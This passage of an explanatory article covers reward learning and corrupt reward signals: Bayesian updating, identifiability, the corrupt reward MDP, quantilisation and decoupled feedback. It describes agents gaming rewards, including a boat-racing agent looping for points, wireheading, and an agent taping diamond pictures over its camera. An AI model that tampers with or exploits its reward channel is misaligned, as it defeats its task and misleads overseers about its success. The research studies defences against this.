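# Learning the correct reward function when an agent is uncertain which environment it is in

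## Rewards, environments and what an agent can be unsure of

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act from rewards, which are numbers that score what it does. In the standard set-up, the agent does not know its environment at first, but it can assume that its goal is to maximise the rewards it receives. In reward learning, the agent cannot assume this. It has to infer what it is meant to achieve from readings, examples of good behaviour or people's answers, often while it is still learning how its environment responds to it.

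The motive for learning a reward function is practical. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that people find it very hard to write a reward function that reliably produces the right behaviour in complex real-world tasks. For example, the owner of a cleaning robot wants a clean flat but can't measure cleanliness directly. A crude substitute, such as litres of dust collected, would favour a robot that empties its bag on the carpet and collects the same dust again.

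### The robot's problem as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe the robot's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), dynamics, a reward function and a discount rate. A state specifies where the robot is, which rooms are dirty and how much charge the battery holds. The actions include moving to the next room, vacuuming and docking. The dynamics give the probability of each next state after each action. For example, vacuuming a dirty kitchen might leave it clean with probability 0.8 and still dirty with probability 0.2. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

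The reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each step from one state to the next. The discount rate γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead is worth 7.29 now.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. In a known MDP, these probabilities need to depend only on the current state. A learning agent's policy takes into account the whole history of actions and observations, because what the agent should do in the hall may depend on what it saw in the kitchen an hour ago. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it collects on average, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

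An agent can lose reward while it learns, and the usual measure of this loss is regret. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, define regret as the difference between the total undiscounted true reward the agent can expect to collect up to some time and the total it could expect if it had known its environment from the start and followed the best policy. Suppose the owner cares only about the kitchen, and each step spent cleaning it earns 1. A robot that knows this earns 100 in 100 steps. A robot that spends its first 20 steps on the study earns 80, and its regret is 20. Everitt and colleagues then take the worst case over all the environments the agent might face, so a robot can't achieve low regret merely by guessing right about one flat.

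### Three kinds of uncertainty

In a flat it has never seen, the robot may not know the dynamics, such as whether the hall rug jams the brush. It may also not know the true reward, which is the reward function it is meant to maximise. For example, the owner might care about the kitchen or about the study. Finally, the robot may not know how its reward reading is produced. The sensor that scores its work could be accurate everywhere, or it could give the maximum score wherever the air is damp.

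The owner's wishes and the sensor's faults can produce identical evidence, so they are worth modelling separately. Everitt and colleagues describe a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and then shows the maximum reward. From the reading alone, the robot can't tell whether the shower is the best place in the house or the sensor is wet. Their model therefore has a true reward for each state and a separate corruption function that turns the true reward in that state into the reading the agent gets there.

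All of these doubts can be combined into one list of candidate environments. Each candidate fully describes one way the world might be, specifying the dynamics, the true reward and how the readings arise. With two possibilities for the rug, two for the owner and two for the sensor, the robot has eight candidate environments. Its prior is the probability it gives each of them before seeing any evidence. If it puts 0.3 on a jamming rug, 0.5 on an owner who cares about the kitchen and 0.9 on a sound sensor, and treats these as independent, then the flat with all three features gets 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.135. The robot doesn't have to treat them as independent. If damp flats tend to have both curling rugs and faulty sensors, the prior can put extra weight on that combination.

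Mainstream reinforcement learning has a version of this construction called the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, describe it as a joint prior over dynamics and rewards, which amounts to a prior over possible MDPs. The agent's policy then depends on its current belief as well as its current state. In principle this determines exactly how much exploration is worthwhile, but there are far too many combinations of state and belief to search through. A common shortcut is to hold the belief fixed while planning and treat the average of the candidate environments as the real one. An agent that plans this way assigns no value to gaining information, so it needs a separate incentive to explore. Ma and Lee provide one by mixing a term for the agent's remaining uncertainty into the reward.

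### From an observation to a belief about rewards

Evidence turns the prior into a posterior, the probabilities the agent holds after seeing it. Bayes' rule does the work:

posterior of an environment = its prior × the probability of the evidence in that environment ÷ the overall probability of the evidence

In a simpler case, the robot's list has only two environments. The owner cares about the kitchen in the first and the study in the second, and the robot gives each environment a prior probability of 0.5. An owner who cares about the kitchen leaves the kitchen door open on 90% of mornings, while one who cares about the study does so on 30%. This morning the door is open. Multiplying each prior by the likelihood of an open door gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the first environment and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the second. These sum to 0.60, so the posterior probability of the first environment is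 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75.

If the mornings are independent, an open door on the second morning raises the posterior to 0.9. A closed door on the first morning would have lowered it to 0.125. A closed door is stronger evidence than an open one because its probability is 0.1 in one environment and 0.7 in the other. Before looking, the robot expects an open door with probability 0.6, so its expected posterior is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, the same as its prior. An agent that updates correctly can expect its belief to change, but not in a particular direction on average.

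Bayes' rule also works on a whole history of actions and observations. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) splits the probability of a history into one factor for the environment and one for the agent's policy. The policy factor is the same for every candidate environment, so it cancels. The rule can also update beliefs about several uncertain things at once. In *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each update multiplies the belief in an environment by the probability of the observed next state and the probability of the accompanying reward in that environment. If the sensor may be faulty, the reward probability must be replaced by the probability of the sensor's reading, given both the true reward and how the sensor reports it.

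What the robot needs in the end is a belief about rewards, and Armstrong and colleagues get there with one more sum:

probability of a reward function = the sum, over all candidate environments, of (probability of that reward function in the environment × posterior of the environment)

When each environment fully determines the reward, as with the two owners, the sum gives each reward the posterior probability of its environment, which is 0.75 for the kitchen reward. In other cases, the environment only makes a reward more or less likely. If the kitchen reward is the true one with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second, the robot's belief in it is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. The sum also combines the probabilities of environments that share a reward. Of the eight flats in the longer list, four have an owner who cares about the kitchen, and a robot can learn the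 reward by becoming nearly certain that it lives in one of those four, even if it has no idea about the rug. The formula assumes that the environment had settled the reward before the robot did anything.

### When data can settle the reward

Some uncertainty remains however much evidence the robot collects. If two candidate environments give every observation the same probability, whatever the robot does, then each update multiplies the probabilities of both environments by the same number. A robot that starts by assigning 0.5 to each will still assign 0.5 to each after a million observations.

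Skalse and colleagues give a general way to tell when ambiguity about the reward function matters. Each possible reward function would produce certain data if it were the true one. With unlimited data, a learner can rule out every function that would have produced different data, but no others. If all the surviving functions lead to the same answer for what the learner will compute, typically a best policy, the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter. So a reward function is identifiable when the available kind of data determines it up to differences that never change what is best to do.

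Behaviour is one important kind of data. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward is not identifiable from such data in general, even with perfect information about the optimal behaviour.

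Suppose a robot watches its owner clean, and the owner always does the kitchen before the study. The kitchen might matter twice as much as the study, or fifty times as much. In this flat the robot can copy the order without knowing which. In a flat where the kitchen door takes an hour to open, what it should do depends on how much more the kitchen matters. Skalse and Abate (2024) show the general form of this result in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For the standard models of how behaviour relates to reward, the ambiguity does no harm as long as the learner uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, but the reward is not guaranteed to carry over to a new one.

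Two differences are harmless everywhere, provided the task continues indefinitely. The first is a constant added to every reward. Add c to each step and every policy collects an extra c + γc + γ²c + …, which sums to c ÷ (1 − γ). With c = 2 and γ = 0.9 that is 20 for the best policy and 20 for the worst, and their order stays as it was. The second is multiplication by a positive number, which multiplies the value of every policy by that number and again leaves the order alone. (A negative multiplier would turn the order upside down.)

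The proviso matters when we add a constant to the reward. Suppose the robot loses 1 on every step until it docks, and docking ends the task. The best policy is to dock as soon as possible. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the robot gains 1 for each step it stays out, so the best policy is never to dock.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* describes another harmless change to the reward, a less obvious one now known as potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), the potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward for each step. Along any path, the discounted additions cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(starting state), which no policy can change. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which every state has the same potential.

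Skalse and Abate prove that, when the dynamics and discount are fixed, only three kinds of change to a reward function leave the ranking of all policies intact: positive scaling, potential shaping, and shifting reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. That average depends on the dynamics, so an agent unsure of its dynamics may not know whether a change of the third kind preserves the ranking. Suppose one reward function gives a robot 2 for vacuuming that works and 0 for vacuuming that fails, while another gives it 1 for vacuuming either way. If vacuuming works half the time, both average 1, and the robot doesn't need to know which is correct. If it works nine times in ten, the first averages 1.8 and the second still averages 1. A robot that has yet to learn how well its brush works therefore can't ignore the difference between them.

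### What safety adds

An agent could learn the true reward perfectly and still do badly, so learning a reward safely also means avoiding irreversible loss. For example, the robot could find out whether the owner values the old vase on the shelf by pushing it off and watching the reaction, but this would destroy the vase. If the vase was worth 1 per step to the owner, the robot's regret would then grow by 1 on every later step, however well it cleaned.

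Much of the theory leaves this problem out. For some of their results, Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite expected time, which rules out traps, the situations that permanently lower the value it can reach. The choice of regret measure can also hide the problem. Ma and Lee measure regret at each step, comparing the best policy with the agent's policy from the agent's current state. Once the vase is broken, even the best policy cannot restore it, so the robot's later regret can be zero by this measure. Everitt and colleagues compare whole histories from the starting state, so their measure still includes the loss.

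Conversely, if the kitchen is on the way to the study and both need cleaning, a robot with no idea which one the owner prefers may lose nothing by starting with the kitchen.

### Observed, assumed, recovered

To judge any claim that an agent can learn its reward, we need to know what the agent observes, what it assumes, and what it can recover from the two together. In the example of the two owners, the robot observes a door and can recover which room the owner cares about, but not how much the owner cares about it.

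Most of the risk lies in the assumptions. The robot assumed that its list contained the real flat. If the owner cares only about the balcony, which is not on the list, the robot will never learn this, however many mornings it observes. It also assumed that the figures 0.9 and 0.3 were correct. If the door is instead open half the time whatever the owner wants, it carries no information, but each open door still triples the robot's odds on the kitchen and each closed door divides them by seven. After ten of each, the robot holds odds of about 4,800 to 1 that the owner cares about the study. Skalse and Abate find the same fragility in inverse reinforcement learning, where even a mild mistake about the discount rate or the dynamics can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

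## A reward sensor that may be wrong

Most learning agents treat the reward they observe as the reward they are meant to maximize. This is a mistake for the robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower. Ordinary noise averages out over many visits because the sensor reads too high as often as too low, but the shower sensor reads the maximum every time, so more readings will not correct the error. Everitt and colleagues built their model for errors of this kind.

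The problem also includes cases where no sensor is broken. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets. It scored well but lost every race. An agent might also take control of the channel that delivers its reward and give itself the maximum, which researchers call wireheading. In each case, the agent observes a high reward when the true reward is low.

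### The corrupt reward MDP

A corrupt reward MDP is an ordinary MDP with a corruption function C added. It has finitely many states, actions and possible rewards, and the rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each state s has a true reward R(s), from which C produces the agent's reading:

reading in state s = C(s, R(s))

In the shower, C returns 1 whatever the true reward is. In a kitchen where the sensor works, C returns the true reward. A state is corrupt if C can alter the reward there. The robot always sees its state and the sensor's reading, but never the true reward R(s).

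The robot's candidate environments form a class of corrupt reward MDPs, one for each combination of possible dynamics, true reward function and corruption function. A policy's worst-case regret is its highest regret across the class.

### Why no policy works without assumptions

Suppose the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function that can be built from them. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for any starting state and any number of steps, every policy then has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem.

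The proof pairs each environment with a mirror. The mirror has the same dynamics, but its true reward in each state is 1 − R(s), so the best places become the worst. Its corruption function C⁻ first undoes this reversal and then distorts the reward exactly as the original does, which means C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x). Because the class contains every function of both kinds, it contains the mirror. The reading in state s of the mirror is

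C⁻(s, 1 − R(s)) = C(s, 1 − (1 − R(s))) = C(s, R(s))

which is also the reading in the original. Since the dynamics match too, any given policy produces each history of states, actions and readings with the same probability in both environments. The robot therefore behaves the same way in both.

The next step is to add up the true reward. Let G be the total that a policy can expect over t steps in the original environment. At every step, the true rewards in the original and the mirror add up to 1, so the same policy can expect t − G in the mirror. Let M be the highest total any policy could expect in the original and m the lowest. The policy that does worst in the original does best in the mirror, where it gets t − m. The regrets are therefore:

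- in the original: M − G
- in the mirror: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

These add up to M − m for every policy, so at least one of them is (M − m) ÷ 2 or more. The worst policy in the original environment has regret M − m. The theorem follows if we take the environment with the largest M − m as the original.

For example, suppose a flat has only a kitchen and a shower, and the sensor reads 0.8 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. In the original environment, the kitchen is worth 0.8 and the shower 0. In the mirror, the kitchen is worth 0.2 and the shower 1. If we ignore walking time and the robot spends k of its 100 steps in the shower, its regret is 0.8k in the original and 80 − 0.8k in the mirror. A robot that always stays in the same room, whichever it is, risks a regret of 80. Fifty steps in each room give a regret of 40 in both environments, and no policy has a better worst case. But a robot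 that tosses a coin at the start and spends all its time in one room also has an expected regret of 40 in both environments, so the robot gains nothing by learning.

The theorem puts no limit on the robot's intelligence, memory or time, because readings that are equally likely in both environments never change its belief about which one it is in. (The tests in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) put a language model in a corrupt reward MDP but also give it a verified record, which this robot lacks.)

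Everitt and colleagues find the result unsurprising, because a class that allows every corruption function leaves no connection between readings and true rewards. They take it as a reason to state exactly how the two are related.

### Limits on the corruption

Everitt and colleagues start by limiting where corruption can occur. The designers may have made some states safe, such as a laboratory where they have checked the sensor. At most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. This limit excludes many mirrors. For example, if the sensor works in every room of the original flat, it is upside down in every room of the mirror, so the mirror has more corrupt states than the limit allows.

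In the shower, the reading is 1 but the true reward may be 0, which is the largest error possible. Assuming that readings are never off by more than a small amount would rule out this case.

They then add three conditions that make the environment easy:

- The robot can get from any state to any other in finite expected time, so there are no traps.
- In every state, some action lets the robot stay where it is.
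- Good states are common. For any number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. With ten risky states, at most five can be worth less than 0.5, and at most two less than 0.2.

The condition on good states excludes hopeless searches, such as one where only one state has any value and the sensor reads 0 there. Everitt and colleagues admit that, outside toy problems, an agent can rarely stay wherever it likes. They assume it can partly because this strengthens their next negative result. If an agent fails even in an easy environment, the difficulty of the environment can't be the reason.

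### An agent that treats readings as evidence

A more careful robot would start with a prior over the candidate environments, use each reading as evidence about the true reward, and maximise the expected true reward rather than the readings. Everitt and colleagues prove that this Bayesian agent can still do as badly as one that maximises its readings. In some classes of environments that meet all the conditions above, both agents have a worst-case long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states. This can happen with only two corrupt states.

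Take n = 10 and q = 2. The possible rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the robot can reach any state in one step. It visits them all, and its sensor reads 0.1 in state 1, 0.2 in state 2, and so on up to 1 in state 10. Further visits would give the same readings, so the robot has nothing more to learn. It goes to the state with the highest expected true reward and stays there. Suppose this is state 10.

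The class also contains an environment in which the sensor is wrong in two states. State 10 is really worth 0.1, and state 1 is worth 1. The readings are the same as before, so the robot again settles in state 10. It earns 0.1 per step there, while an agent that knew the true rewards would earn 1 in state 1. The robot's regret is 0.9 per step, which is 1 − 1/10. The environment is still easy, because the true rewards are the same ten numbers in a different order.

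Distrusting high readings doesn't solve the problem. If the robot's prior makes it distrust the highest readings and settle in state 7, there is another environment in which state 7 is worth 0.1 and state 1 is worth 1. The same argument works for any state the robot strictly prefers after seeing all the readings. Almost every prior leads to such a preference in at least one environment.

The regret also grows with the number of states. With 2,000 risky states, of which two are corrupt, it is 0.9995 per step.

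The theorem describes the worst case, which can occur even when the robot reasons well. The robot may have given the harmful environment a prior probability of one in a million, and no other policy would earn more on average under that prior. How much the theorem should worry us depends on how far we trust the prior. If sensor faults were scattered at random, a robot would be very unlucky to settle on one of two bad states among 2,000. But in the shower and the boat race, the false reading itself attracts the agent to the faulty state.

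### Choosing at random among good readings

Anyone who knows the Bayesian robot's prior can work out where it will settle, and therefore where a fault would do the most harm. Everitt and colleagues make the final state unpredictable with quantilising, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The robot wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then lists the states with a reading of at least δ, picks one at random with equal probability, goes there and stays.

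To see what this guarantees, suppose there are N states, all of them risky, and let p = q/N be the largest possible fraction of corrupt states. Because good states are common, the list contains at least (1 − δ)N states. At most q of these are corrupt, and at worst they are worth nothing. So the robot picks a corrupt state with probability at most q ÷ ((1 − δ)N), which is p ÷ (1 − δ). Otherwise it picks a state with a correct reading, which is worth at least δ. This gives

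expected true reward per step ≥ δ × (1 − p ÷ (1 − δ))

(The condition on good states is about true rewards, while the robot makes its list from readings. A good state may be missing from the list because its reading is falsely low, but that uses up one of the q faults, and the bound still holds.)

A higher threshold guarantees more reward from an uncorrupted state, but it also shortens the list, so the robot is more likely to pick a corrupt one. To find the best compromise, write x for 1 − δ and multiply out the right-hand side, which becomes 1 + p − (x + p/x). The sum x + p/x is smallest when x = √p. The best threshold is therefore δ = 1 − √p, and it guarantees an expected true reward of (1 − √p)² per step. Since no agent can earn more than 1 per step,

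long-run regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √p)²

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, √p is about 0.032 and the threshold is about 0.968. The regret is then at most about 0.06 per step. With two corrupt states among 2,000, which is also 0.1%, the Bayesian agent's regret could be 0.9995.

In the example with ten states, p is 0.2 and the best threshold is about 0.55, so the robot chooses among states 6 to 10. If state 10 is really worth 0.1, the robot's average true reward is (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 5 = 0.62, and its regret is 0.38 instead of 0.9. If all the readings are correct, it averages 0.8, while a robot that trusted its sensor would get 1. Quantilising reduces the average reward by 0.2 per step in that case, a kind of loss that Everitt and colleagues consider sometimes reasonable.

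How an agent randomises affects how often it ends up in a corrupt state. Suppose an agent has 100 actions. One leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward slightly below 1, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state where the sensor reads 1 but the true reward is 0. Many learning algorithms usually take the action that looks best and occasionally take a random one. Here the actions that look best lead to the corrupt state, and so do 99% of the random ones. A quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states instead of among the 100 actions, so it picks the uncorrupted state half the time.

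In most real tasks, a robot can't get much reward by staying in one state, so Everitt and colleagues define a more general version of the agent, which picks a policy instead of a state. The agent links each policy to a set of states that supply its readings, allows no overlap between the sets, and favours policies with larger sets. It doesn't simply pick at random from all the policies with high readings, because a hundred different routes might all get their reward from the same shower.

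The guarantee is weaker in this version because the robot spends time travelling. For example, if a robot circles through four rooms and reads 1 in two of them and 0 in the others, its average reading is only 0.5, so the threshold can't be higher than that. The agent would also have to estimate the value of every policy that depends only on the current state. Everitt and colleagues call the agent unsuitable for practical use.

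### The gridworld test

Everitt and colleagues tested the simpler agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, so the sensor read 1 there although the true reward was 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, which the sensor read correctly. Empty tiles gave a reward of 0.1, and walking into a wall gave 0. The agent could move in four directions or stay put.

The experiment compared three quantilising agents with two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the long-term value of each action from the rewards it observes. One version took a random action 10% of the time. The other, softmax, gave every action some probability and favoured those with higher estimated values. Each agent had 100 runs of one million steps. The table shows the average true reward per step.

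| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0085 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.0092 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

The Q-learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Its average reading was about 0.92 in all three set-ups, so anyone looking only at the readings would have thought it was doing very well. With four goal tiles, the quantilising agents had nearly the same average reading but received more than 70 times as much true reward as the Q-learning agent.

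Their results varied a great deal from run to run. With four goal tiles, the standard deviation was between 0.32 and 0.39, because each agent chose one tile and stayed there, either a goal worth 0.9 or the corrupt tile, worth 0. The averages of 0.738, 0.666 and 0.765 correspond to 82, 74 and 85 of the 100 runs ending on a goal. All three thresholds put the same five tiles on the list, so we would expect 80 runs to end on a goal, for an average of 0.72. The differences between the thresholds are small enough to be chance.

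An average of 0.72 is misleading for someone who owns a single robot, because about four robots in five do well and the fifth stands in the shower permanently. A robot that chose again every morning would spread the bad outcomes over its lifetime, but its expected reward would be the same.

The results with one goal tile are harder to explain because the formula's guarantee doesn't cover them. When one tile in 25 is corrupt, the formula recommends a threshold of 1 − √(1/25) = 0.8. It assumes that good states are common enough for at least a fifth of the tiles, or five, to be on the list. With four goal tiles the list has exactly five, and the agent's 0.765 is above the guaranteed 0.64. With one goal tile the list has only two, the goal and the corrupt tile.

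The shortage of good tiles can't be the whole explanation. The goal tile reads 0.9, which is above all three thresholds, so the agent as defined should choose it half the time and average 0.45 at every threshold. The measured average was fairly close to this at a threshold of 0.2 (0.378), but far below it at 0.5 (0.133) and 0.8 (0.049). The agent in the experiment seems to have differed from the one defined. Everitt and colleagues note only that the best threshold varies with the number of goal tiles.

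### Later work on the limits of the model

Everitt and colleagues leave several problems open. The agent might not see its state accurately. The corruption might change over time, perhaps because of what the agent does. There might be infinitely many states, so that the agent could never visit them all. They also ask for a quantilising agent that is efficient enough to use.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, applied the method to human demonstrations. Carey treats the true reward as the sum of a score the designers wrote down and a hidden part they left out. The agent ranks the demonstrations by the written score and imitates a random one from, say, the top tenth. It therefore takes any action at most ten times as often as the demonstrators do. If the hidden part lowers the demonstrators' true reward by at most 0.5 on average, it lowers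 the agent's by at most 5 on average.

This argument works only if the hidden part can lower the true reward but never raise it, as when a sensor reads too high but never too low. In that case, quantilising gives the best possible guarantee. If the hidden part can raise the true reward without limit but lower it only by a limited amount, either imitating the demonstrators or maximising the written score gives the best guarantee. If it can raise or lower the true reward without limit, only imitation gives any guarantee.

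Carey's experiments don't follow the theory closely. In a driving task, a hopping task and a pinball game, the quantilising agents did better than agents that had learned to maximise the written score, but one of them clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task. The guarantee applied only in the pinball game, where the quantilising agents did somewhat worse than imitation.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the more basic questions of where a trusted set of options comes from and how a designer should choose the level of risk. As the designer makes the agent more selective, its performance may improve until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

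The later paper *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) examines corruption that the agent itself can cause. It distinguishes between an agent that changes the program that computes its reward and one that feeds the program false information. In its example of false information, an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area in a grid. Neither the agent nor the reward program sees the whole grid, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. It gets the highest reward reading by covering the lens with pictures and walking to the goal area.

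One of their remedies bases the reward on the agent's belief about where the diamonds are, instead of on what the camera currently shows. An agent that remembers taping on the pictures will not believe that the diamonds are real. This works only if the observations sometimes reveal how the task is going and the reward program interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. To keep the agent from changing the reward program, they propose that it judge future plans by the current program, so that it gains nothing by planning to replace that program.

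These remedies remove the agent's reason to tamper with its reward, but they don't limit its regret if the sensor fails on its own. The 2021 paper also considers agents that infer a true reward they never see, and finds that they share the Bayesian robot's weakness. Their inferences depend heavily on their prior and on their assumptions about how the evidence arises. The designer has to supply those assumptions, because the agent can't learn them from its data.

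Separate research studies bandits, problems where an agent repeatedly chooses among the same few actions and has no changing state to track. According to *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, this research, including work by Lykouris and colleagues (2018), limits regret when an adversary corrupts the rewards. The agent doesn't have to work out which rewards are false.

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that tries to find the corrupt states directly. It assumes that the true reward changes gradually from one state to the next, while corruption produces sudden spikes. The designer supplies a distance between states, and the true rewards of two states can't differ by more than that distance. Two states conflict if their reward readings differ by more. The algorithm starts with the state that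 has the most conflicts and marks states as corrupt one by one, until it reaches a state that doesn't conflict with any remaining state. This finds all the corrupt states and no others, as long as every corrupt state has more conflicts than any uncorrupted state.

In one test grid, the true reward differs by at most 1 between adjacent tiles. The sensor reads 11 at a corner tile but 7 and 6 at its neighbours, so the 11 must be corrupt. The algorithm replaces it with the lowest value that fits the remaining readings. Because one neighbour reads 7, that value is 6, which is the corner's true reward.

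In this grid and a second one, an agent that trusted its readings earned an average true reward of 48 per episode. An agent that used the algorithm reached the optimum of 64, although it needed about twice as many episodes as one that saw the true reward. The theory guarantees an optimal policy only if the agent can follow one without entering a corrupt state. Every optimal policy in the second grid enters a corrupt state, but the agent still learned one.

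For the robot in the flat, the method's weak point is that someone has to choose the distance correctly. The true reward might jump at the bathroom door. If damp air raised the readings gradually from the hall to the shower, there would be no spike to find. The method checks the shower's reading only by comparing it with readings for other places. The robot would have better evidence if it could learn the shower's reward while standing somewhere dry.

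## Checking one reward from several places

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the only evidence about a state's reward comes from readings taken in that state, so nothing contradicts a falsely high reading. In decoupled feedback, as Everitt and colleagues call it, an agent in one state may learn the reward of another. From the kitchen, for example, the robot could ask its owner how valuable time in the shower is, and the answer wouldn't pass through a wet sensor.

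In their model, an agent in state s receives the name of a randomly chosen state s′ and a reading of the reward there. The reading may be blank, which means the agent can't learn about s′ from s. A state now counts as corrupt if the readings an agent takes there can be false, whichever state they describe. This suits a sensor that fails in damp air, because the fault depends on where the robot is, not on which room it is measuring. As before, the designers may know that some states are safe, and at most q of the others are corrupt. Some such limit is necessary because the no-free-lunch theorem also applies here. Without one, an agent can't tell a world without corruption from one where every state gives the same false readings.

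### Two states and one possible fault

Suppose a flat has only a hall and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. With decoupled feedback, the robot reads 0 for the hall and 1 for the kitchen from both rooms. With ordinary feedback, it gets the same reading for each room, but only while in that room. The table shows which rooms would have to be corrupt to explain these readings.

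| True rewards (hall, kitchen) | Decoupled feedback | Ordinary feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | neither | neither |
| 0, 0 | both | kitchen |
| 1, 1 | both | hall |
| 1, 0 | both | both |

Only one state can be corrupt, so decoupled feedback leaves one possibility and ordinary feedback leaves three.

In this tiny flat, the robot can act well without knowing which of the three is correct, because the kitchen is at least as good as the hall in all of them. But if we add a laboratory known to earn 0.5 per step, the robot should stay in the kitchen if the kitchen is worth 1 and may do better in the laboratory if the kitchen is worth 0.

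### Why more than 2q observers are enough

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected number of steps, provided it can get from any state to any other and each state meets at least one of these conditions:

- The agent can observe the state's reward from a safe state.
- The agent can observe the state's reward from more than 2q states.

The proof uses a majority vote. A reading from a safe state is true, so the agent can accept it. If no safe state provides a reading, at least 2q + 1 other states do. At most q of these are corrupt, so the true reward gets at least q + 1 votes and any false value gets at most q. A random walk eventually collects all the readings.

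For example, if q = 3, the robot needs seven states from which it can observe the shower's reward. At worst, three of them show 1 and the other four show the true value, 0. With six states, three could show 1 and three could show 0, and the robot couldn't tell which value was correct.

An agent can sometimes manage with fewer observers by working out which states are corrupt. Suppose six states provide readings for the shower, and one of them also gives a reading for the kitchen that contradicts one from the laboratory, a safe state. The robot now knows that the contradicting state is corrupt and can discard everything it observed there. At most two of the five remaining observers are corrupt, so a majority vote works again.

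With decoupled feedback, the Bayesian agent's average regret per step also falls to zero under the conditions of the theorem. With only ordinary readings, it could lose almost 1 per step. The proof compares it with an agent that explores until it has learned the rewards and then uses a standard learning algorithm, so that its average regret falls to zero in every candidate environment. If the Bayesian agent kept losing a fixed amount per step in an environment to which it gave nonzero prior probability, its expected regret would eventually exceed the exploring agent's. This can't happen, because the Bayesian agent chooses its policy to minimise expected regret.

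### How long it may take

The proof also gives an upper limit on the expected learning time:

expected steps ≤ 4D × |A|^(2D) × |S|³

Here |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. D is the diameter, the expected time to travel by the best route between the two states that are farthest apart.

The limit assumes that the agent chooses its actions at random. Over 2D steps, it has a probability of at least 1 ÷ |A|^(2D) of following the best route to a given state, and that route reaches the state within 2D steps at least half the time. The expected wait for one visit is therefore at most 4D × |A|^(2D) steps. Each visit gives a reading about one random state, so the expected wait for a particular reading is |S| times longer. There are |S|² combinations of a state to visit and a state that the reading is about.

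With ten states, four actions and a diameter of 5, the limit is 4 × 5 × 4¹⁰ × 10³, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ steps. At one step per second, this is more than 660 years.

Most of that time comes from the random walk. A robot that already knew its way around would need to visit a state about 29 times, on average, to receive readings there about all ten states. Doing this at all ten states would take about 290 visits of at most six steps each, or fewer than 2,000 steps. "Learnable" in the theorem means only that the expected time is finite, so anyone who wants to use the method needs a better way to explore.

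### Which sources meet the condition

Ordinary rewards fail the test whenever corruption is possible, because each state's reward is observed only from that state, and 1 is greater than 2q only if q is zero.

Stories, including news reports, novels and films, do much better. They describe what people value, and in 2016 Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed that artificial agents learn from them. A robot could hear stories in many rooms, and a story can be about any room, so a state could well have more than 2q observers. In a corrupt state, the robot might hear only stories about how great it is.

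Careful human evaluation can meet the other condition. A person occasionally assesses a situation thoroughly and tells the agent the result. If the robot receives these assessments back in the laboratory, one safe state is enough for it to learn about the whole flat.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, is less secure. An agent and a person act in the same environment and try to maximise the same true reward, which only the person knows. The agent infers the reward from what the person does. For example, if a robot's owner goes to the kitchen when the study was just as close, the robot learns that the kitchen is worth at least as much as the study. But the robot learns only about states within a few steps of where it is, so many states may have too few observers.

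Some safety researchers argued that such an agent is immune to corruption, because it uses its observations only as evidence about the reward and has no incentive to corrupt that evidence. Others thought it was as vulnerable as an agent that reads its reward from a sensor. Everitt and colleagues show with an example that the agent can fail.

### A misread action

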